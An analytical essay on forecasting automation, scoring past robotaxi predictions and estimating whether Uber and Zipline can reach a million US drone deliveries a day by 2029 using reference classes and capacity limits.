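Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* cites forecasts by executives at Baidu and Lyft. AEI's *Your autonomous vehicle ride might take a while* adds forecasts from General Motors and Ford, and Al-Sibai quotes Musk saying in 2019 that he was "very confident" about a million Tesla robotaxis. The easiest forecast to score is in Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018). Waymo, Google's sister company, planned to add as many as 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for about a million trips a day. Jaguar was to deliver them by 2022.

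| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Wang Jin, Baidu | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Missed |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft trips in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Before 2019 | General Motors | Mass production of cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2019 | Missed |
| Before 2021 | Ford | The same | 2021 | Missed |
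| 2018 | Waymo | Enough cars for about a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 7,000 trips a day in May 2024 |
| 2019 | Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| 2025 | Waymo | A million rides a week | End of 2026 | "Over half a million" in November 2026 |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 such forecasts that executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

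By then, though, robotaxis were an ordinary sight in several American cities. Waymo provided 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*), 250,000 in April 2025 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*) and 500,000 in March 2026. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. The company's co-chief executive said that trips had quadrupled (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026).

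| Year | Waymo rides | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 4 to 5 million | – |
| 2025 | 15 million | More than threefold |
| 2026 | About 25 to 30 million, estimated from weekly figures | 1.7 to 2 times |

Robotaxis have become more than a curiosity, so the missed dates were a poor guide to their future. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would open in a major US city before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", but he didn't count his prediction as wrong because people help the cars remotely.

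Self-driving cars need remote help less often than Brooks thought. He wrote that they were believed to need it every few miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulator data, which show 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles. If each stop took five minutes, about 27 full-time workers could have handled them all. The count may leave out help given to moving cars.

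The average need for help can mislead, because many cars sometimes need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at the same time that responses came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A company with only enough staff for an ordinary day would have had far too few people. Many warehouse robots that share one model could also need help at once when a supplier changes its boxes.

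Waymo's growth has also slowed. Its weekly rides grew tenfold from May 2024 to March 2026. At that pace they would have doubled again by October, so the goal in Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) of a million a week by the end of 2026 was reasonable. But FutureSearch, an automated forecasting service, reports that Waymo's public figure in mid-November was still "over half a million", and estimates the true number at 550,000 to 700,000. In California, Hubbard found that rides set a monthly record in September but fell slightly from the second quarter to the third. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

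Edge cases were part of the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and six days later the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

The 2018 plan still looks far too optimistic. It required each car to make 50 trips a day, while Waymo's fleet averaged about 18 in mid-2026. If rides double every year, Waymo will reach a million rides a day around 2030, eight years later than planned.

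Waymo's growth also doesn't show that its service is profitable. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. If Waymo caused the entire loss, it lost about $300 per ride. The division has other businesses, and much of the money goes on expansion, so the loss on an ordinary ride must be much smaller. But few robot start-ups could afford to lose money on that scale. General Motors gave up on Cruise, the early leader in San Francisco, in December 2024.

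### Who expects capable robots, and when?

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded Physical Intelligence, is among the optimists. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median estimate of about 2030 for robots that can run a household on their own. He expects robots to collect data as soon as they do useful work. That data would improve the robots, which would lead to more work.

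Patel asked why robots wouldn't take as long as self-driving cars. Levine answered that machine perception is much better than when Google started its car project in 2009, and that a robot can often correct a mistake and learn from it. That is a good reply for laundry, but a weaker one for handling glassware or helping an elderly person down the stairs. Levine's company also benefits if investors believe the date he predicted.

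Brooks, who is usually quoted for the opposing view, expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones through 2035. Both forecasts could be right, since a slow robot with grippers might keep a house tidy and still be very bad at sewing on a button. But they conflict if running a household includes fiddly jobs like that, as most people would assume.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029. Erdil has long argued that automating the thinking in research speeds it up less than many people expect, because research also needs experiments and computing power. Full automation is much harder to achieve than a useful household robot, so someone could agree with both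 Levine's 2030 and Erdil's 2040.

Davidson and Hadshar could agree with either date, because their argument concerns what happens afterwards.

### How the choice of comparison changes the forecast

Much of the disagreement comes from forecasters' choice of reference class, the set of past cases they start from. Suppose makers ship 55,000 humanoid robots in 2026, and shipments then grow as fast as one of three earlier technologies did.

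| Reference class | What grew | Growth per year | Humanoids shipped in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Installations, 2014 to 2024 | 7 to 10 percent | 70,000 to 80,000 |
| Delivery drones | Deliveries worldwide, 2021 to 2026 | 40 to 55 percent | 200,000 to 320,000 |
| Robotaxis | Waymo's weekly rides, May 2024 to November 2026 | 150 to 190 percent | 2 to 4 million |

The highest row is at least 25 times the lowest, although all three start from the same number. IDC's forecast of 750,000 falls between the drone and robotaxi rows. The lower two rows are probably too generous because they are based on deliveries and rides rather than machines, and those can grow without new machines if each one makes more trips. The robotaxi row also starts just as Waymo began growing quickly, and starting in 2018 would have given a very different result.

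The table has no row for language models because copying software costs almost nothing. They may still be the best guide to how fast skills spread. Since October 2026, customers have been able to run Physical Intelligence's models on their own robots over the internet, so an improvement could reach many robots in a day. But someone still has to build each robot, including its motors and gears, and industrial robots are a better guide to that.

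Another comparison uses development time. Amazon took 13 years from Bezos's broadcast to reach thousands of drone deliveries a day, and Google's car project took 15 years to reach 50,000 rides a week. Tesla announced Optimus in 2021, so the same intervals would put humanoids at a similar stage between 2034 and 2036. This estimate leaves out technologies that never arrived, such as flying cars, and including them would make the wait look longer. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Honda showed its walking humanoid ASIMO in 2000, and counting from then, useful humanoids should have arrived between 2013 and 2015.

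## How can this record be used to judge a new forecast?

On 17 August 2026 Uber announced that it would invest in Zipline and offer Zipline's drone delivery on Uber Eats. The companies aim to make a million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029. This is a good forecast to practise on because the deadline is three years away and Zipline publishes enough figures for a rough check.

### What exactly is the target?

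Reports of the target differ. Axios' *Uber and Zipline target one million Uber Eats drone deliveries per day* (2026) counts only Uber Eats orders, while Chain Store Age writes that the companies aim to reach a million jointly. Walmart's Zipline orders might count towards a joint total. DroneXL (2026) adds that the target is for deliveries in the United States. It is also unclear whether one record day before Christmas would meet the target.

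The forecast can fairly be read as counting all of Zipline's US deliveries, averaged over December 2029. That is easier to achieve than a million Uber Eats orders, so anyone who doubts it has even more reason to doubt the stricter version.

### How fast would deliveries have to grow?

Zipline made more than a million deliveries around Dallas between 1 January and 5 November 2026, an average of at least 3,200 a day. That average describes the middle of the period, early June, about 3.6 years before the deadline. The required growth per year is therefore

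(1,000,000 ÷ 3,200)^(1/3.6) ≈ 4.9

DroneXL started from Zipline's worldwide rate in August, one delivery every 20 seconds or 4,320 a day, and calculated growth of 14 percent a month, which is also nearly fivefold a year. To be on track for the target, Zipline should be making about 8,000 US deliveries a day at the end of 2026.

Zipline doesn't publish a US delivery rate, but its totals allow an estimate. In January it reported a delivery every 30 seconds worldwide, or 2,880 a day. If 1,000 of those were abroad, close to McKinsey's 2023 figure for all of Africa, about 1,900 a day were in the United States. By mid-August Zipline's lifetime total had risen from 2 million to more than 2.7 million, which on the same assumption means slightly over half a million US deliveries so far that year. To pass a million around Dallas by 5 November, Zipline had to make nearly half a million more in 80 days,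 or about 6,000 a day.

Going from 1,900 to 6,000 deliveries a day in eight months is roughly fivefold growth a year, which is what the target requires. But this estimate depends heavily on how many deliveries Zipline made abroad. If it made 500 a day there, US growth was about 2.5-fold a year, and if it made 1,500, US growth was more than elevenfold.

It is harder to judge whether such growth can last. In January Zipline said its US deliveries had grown by about 15 percent a week for seven months. If they had continued at that pace from 1,900 a day, they would have reached a million a day in early December 2026, three years ahead of the target.

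The next table starts from 8,000 a day at the end of 2026 and applies the growth rates of several reference classes.

| Growth after 2026 | Based on | Deliveries a day, end of 2029 | A million a day reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 55 percent a year | Delivery drones worldwide, 2021 to 2026 | 22,000 to 30,000 | 2038 to 2041 |
| Twofold a year | Zipline worldwide, January to August 2026 | 64,000 | End of 2033 |
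| 2.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year | Waymo's weekly rides, 2024 to 2026 | 125,000 to 195,000 | 2031 to 2032 |
| Fivefold, then threefold, then twofold | An invented slowdown | 240,000 | Early 2032 |
| Fivefold every year | The target | 1 million | End of 2029 |

The invented slowdown deserves some weight because Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025 and then at most doubled in 2026.

### Are there enough customers, sites and drones?

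Demand doesn't rule out Zipline's target. Sataua reports Zipline's estimate that Americans already receive 5.5 billion instant deliveries a year, excluding those by Amazon, UPS and FedEx. That is about 15 million a day, and Zipline would need to make the equivalent of one in 15 of them. By comparison, McKinsey's 2016 forecast required automating the delivery of four in five parcels.

A stricter test is to apply the Dallas area's order rate per person to the whole country. At this autumn's rate, Zipline would make about 250,000 deliveries a day, a quarter of the target. Orders in Dallas are still growing, but the area is unusually well suited to drones.

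The number of sites is a tighter limit. Zipline and Walmart run 21 sites and have agreed to add 300. In the announcement Ohlemeier published, the agreement is "multi-year" and has no completion date. Zipline's plans for Arizona cap each charging hub at 1,000 deliveries a day. If all 321 existing and planned Walmart sites had the same cap and reached it every day, they would supply a third of the target.

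Zipline has other sites, but none is likely to run at full capacity all year. It had 17 sites around Dallas in December 2025. If it had 20 to 30 this autumn, each averaged 200 to 300 deliveries a day. At that rate, a million deliveries a day would take 3,300 to 5,000 sites, and Zipline would have to open three or four every day for three years.

The number of drones needed depends on how many deliveries each one makes. Zipline's factory could build enough in under two years if each drone made 30 a day, but that may be too high. AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston* describes a plan for up to 24 drones at each site making at most 400 deliveries a day, or about 17 per drone. The figure is this low because orders cluster around meal times. If 12 percent of the day's orders arrive in the busiest hour and a drone can make two deliveries an hour, a fleet just large enough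 for that hour averages about 17 deliveries per drone a day.

At 17 a day, Zipline would need about 60,000 drones. Building them would take the factory all three years at its full capacity of 20,000 a year, leaving none to replace worn-out drones. Zipline had previously expected to build only one drone an hour by the end of 2025, or 8,760 a year if the factory never stopped (DroneXL, 2026).

Zipline has more money than any earlier drone company had at this stage, but perhaps not enough. It raised about $800 million in a round that began in January, and $1.5 billion in November at a valuation of $21.5 billion. Even if it spent all of the $1.5 billion on 60,000 drones and nothing on sites, each drone could cost at most $25,000. Dina reports that Zipline's chief executive, Keller Cliffton, acknowledged in November that "this is a different scale and it's going to be hard."

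### Would regulators and towns allow it?

Zipline now seeks permission to operate on a much larger scale. Its 2022 environmental assessment for Pea Ridge, Arkansas, covered up to 20 flights a day (FAA, 2026). The new draft for Arizona covers up to 130,000 deliveries a day, half around Phoenix and half around Tucson. Walsh (2026), in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*, describes 65 charging hubs and 1,300 pick-up points in each area. A drone would fly from a hub to a pick-up point, then to the customer, then back to a hub, so 130,000 deliveries could mean 390,000 flights.

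An applicant has good reason to ask for a high ceiling, since a low one would mean applying again later, so the 130,000 is weak evidence of what Zipline expects to deliver. Even so, to reach a million, the company would need more than 15 areas with ceilings as high as Phoenix's, all fully used.

Approving 1,000 Amazon hubs is much more feasible when one assessment covers a whole metropolitan area than when each site is approved separately. One Arizona assessment covers 130 hubs. DroneXL counts 34 hub approvals in five months of 2026, including 22 in Texas on one day. At that pace, 1,000 approvals would take about 12 years.

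Zipline's start dates for Phoenix are less encouraging, because a plan made a few months ahead has slipped by about a year. In January the company planned to open there in early 2026. By April it hoped to start by the middle of the year, according to Axios' *Zipline bringing autonomous drone deliveries to Phoenix area* (2026), and in August Sataua reported that Phoenix would follow "later this year". Zipline now hopes for early 2027, according to Focal News' *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval for 65,000 Daily Drone Deliveries Over Phoenix* (2026).

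Phoenix could be delayed again. *Comment period extended for Tucson delivery drone proposal* (Brean, 2026) reports that the FAA has extended the deadline for public comments to 24 December. Arizona and 14 other states are also suing the agency over a separate environmental review of drone delivery nationwide. Zipline has put its Tucson plans on hold, according to *What do you think about drones buzzing overhead to deliver packages*, a post by the local blogger carollightwood. A blog is a weak source, but if it is right, half of the 130,000 will go unused for now.

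A draft assessment doesn't guarantee that service will start soon either. The FAA (2025) published one for Zipline in Seattle in autumn 2025, but the company was not serving Seattle in August 2026.

The FAA's Part 108 rule matters less to Zipline than to most operators. The company already has permission to fly beyond the operator's sight in all 50 states, according to DroneXL, and the rule would mainly make its next thousand sites easier to approve. FAA rules don't cover local zoning, though. Most towns around Dallas put up less resistance than McKinney, where the city council rejected a Zipline site in March 2025 before approving it in April. The site opened in November.

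Accidents could also turn towns against the drones. DroneXL's *Amazon Wants 500 Drone Cities. Washington Cleared the Runway* mentions a Zipline drone that came down by parachute on a highway in Cypress, Texas, and hurt nobody. If that happens once a year at 6,000 deliveries a day, it would happen about three times a week at a million deliveries a day.

### A range instead of a date

To grow more than a hundredfold in three years, Zipline needs enough orders, hubs, drones, permissions and money. If each has a 50 to 60 percent chance once the earlier ones are in place, the chance of all five is 3 to 8 percent. These percentages are guesses, but much higher ones would be hard to defend for growth that fast.

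Errors in the score table grew quickly with the length of the forecast. A target set a little over three years ahead might therefore plausibly miss by a factor of 3 to 30, which would mean 33,000 to 330,000 actual deliveries a day.

A reasonable forecast for December 2029 is therefore about 120,000 US deliveries a day as a middle estimate, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 30,000 and 400,000. The chance of a million a day by then is about 5 percent. Zipline may never reach a million. If it does, the early 2030s are the most likely time, but it could take until the 2040s.

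Even the bottom of that range is several times Zipline's current volume. The middle estimate is one-eighth of the target, but still about 20 times the autumn rate around Dallas.

By the end of 2027 the outcome should be much clearer.

| Sign at the end of 2027 | On course | Well behind |
|---|---|---|
| Zipline's US deliveries | About 40,000 a day, one every two seconds | Under 20,000 a day |
| Hubs in use | At least 100, with several hundred more approved | Under 50 |
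| Drone production | More than 10,000 a year and rising | A few thousand a year |
| Phoenix | Thousands of deliveries a day | Not open, or a small pilot |
| Deliveries per hub | Steady or rising as new hubs open | Falling |

The first row matters most. From 20,000 deliveries a day, Zipline would need sevenfold growth in each of the two remaining years. New hubs without orders would be a bad sign, as they were for Walmart and DroneUp. A fleet can be mostly idle even when it has orders. Zipline's four drones serving the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, make about 20 deliveries a week.

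### The procedure

The same steps work for other forecasts of automation:

1. Fix the quantity, place and date. If reports disagree, choose one reading and write it down before looking at the numbers.
2. Find today's rate, from totals on two dates if the company doesn't publish it, and calculate the yearly growth required.
3. List what must be true at the deadline, in physical units such as sites and machines, and compare each with what exists or is on order.
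4. Choose at least three reference classes, including a slow one and a fast one, and run each forward from today's rate.
5. Give a range that covers most of those results, then widen it if the forecast reaches more than two or three years ahead.
6. Name the figures that would show, about a third of the way to the deadline, whether the forecast is on course.

The list in step 3 should contain only conditions that the forecast really can't do without, which for Zipline would exclude Part 108.

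### The same steps for humanoid robots

IDC's forecast that makers will ship more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030 easily passes the first two steps, because shipments are already growing faster than the forecast requires.

But most people who cite such a forecast want to know how much work the robots will do. Shipment counts don't measure that, so the data needed for step 2 is missing.

Suppose factories and warehouses take 18 percent of the 750,000 robots in IDC's forecast, the share Counterpoint found in early 2026. If each robot works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, together they do the work of about 135,000 full-time employees. If each works 2,000 hours at a tenth of a person's speed, the figure is 13,500. If the share rises to 60 percent and each robot works 6,000 hours at full speed, it is 1.35 million. The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest, even though all three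 assume that IDC's forecast is exactly right.

For now, a forecast of the work humanoids will do in 2030 has to span about two orders of magnitude. Studying more reference classes won't narrow that range, but a few factories could narrow it a lot by publishing tasks per robot per shift and hours of human help, as delivery companies publish their delivery totals.

### What does it cost to be wrong?

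Dividing every company's target by a large number is an unreliable way to adjust a new forecast. In 2022 Walmart claimed capacity for a million drone packages a year, about 170 times its early volume, so dividing the claim by 170 would have given the right figure that year. But in 2026 Walmart made about a million drone deliveries between late May and early November alone, and the same rule would have underestimated its volume by a factor of more than 100.

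Haye Kesteloo, who writes DroneXL, made a milder version of this mistake. Kesteloo had argued since 2024 that flying toothpaste across town could never justify its cost. DroneXL (2026) then reported that Walmart had made 40 percent of its first million drone deliveries in a single quarter of 2026, and that most were the small convenience orders Kesteloo had dismissed. In August, Kesteloo admitted that parts of the argument "have aged badly". That admission is consistent with Kesteloo's continuing view that the Uber and Zipline target is "a number chosen to be repeated, not a number anyone has costed".

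How much a 5 percent chance matters depends on the decision. Preparing for an event is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the event happens, *L* is the loss that preparation would prevent and *C* is what the preparation costs. In an invented example, a suburb can write zoning rules for drone hubs now for $50,000, or face $2 million of disputes and relocations if a million deliveries a day arrive and it has no rules. At 5 percent the expected loss is $100,000, so it should write the rules, even though it will probably never see that many drones.

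A courier company deciding whether to stop recruiting faces the opposite case. If it stops and the drones don't come, it loses orders in 19 cases out of 20. It does better to keep recruiting and check the figures at the end of 2027, because it can easily cut recruitment later but would struggle to restart it quickly.

Outcomes short of the target also matter to planners. If Dallas has a proportionate share of the country's 15 million daily instant deliveries, it has about 350,000. Zipline's 6,000 a day there are already nearly 2 percent of that, and 20,000 would be about 6 percent. A restaurant or courier firm in Dallas would notice that change even if Zipline were still missing its national target by a factor of ten.
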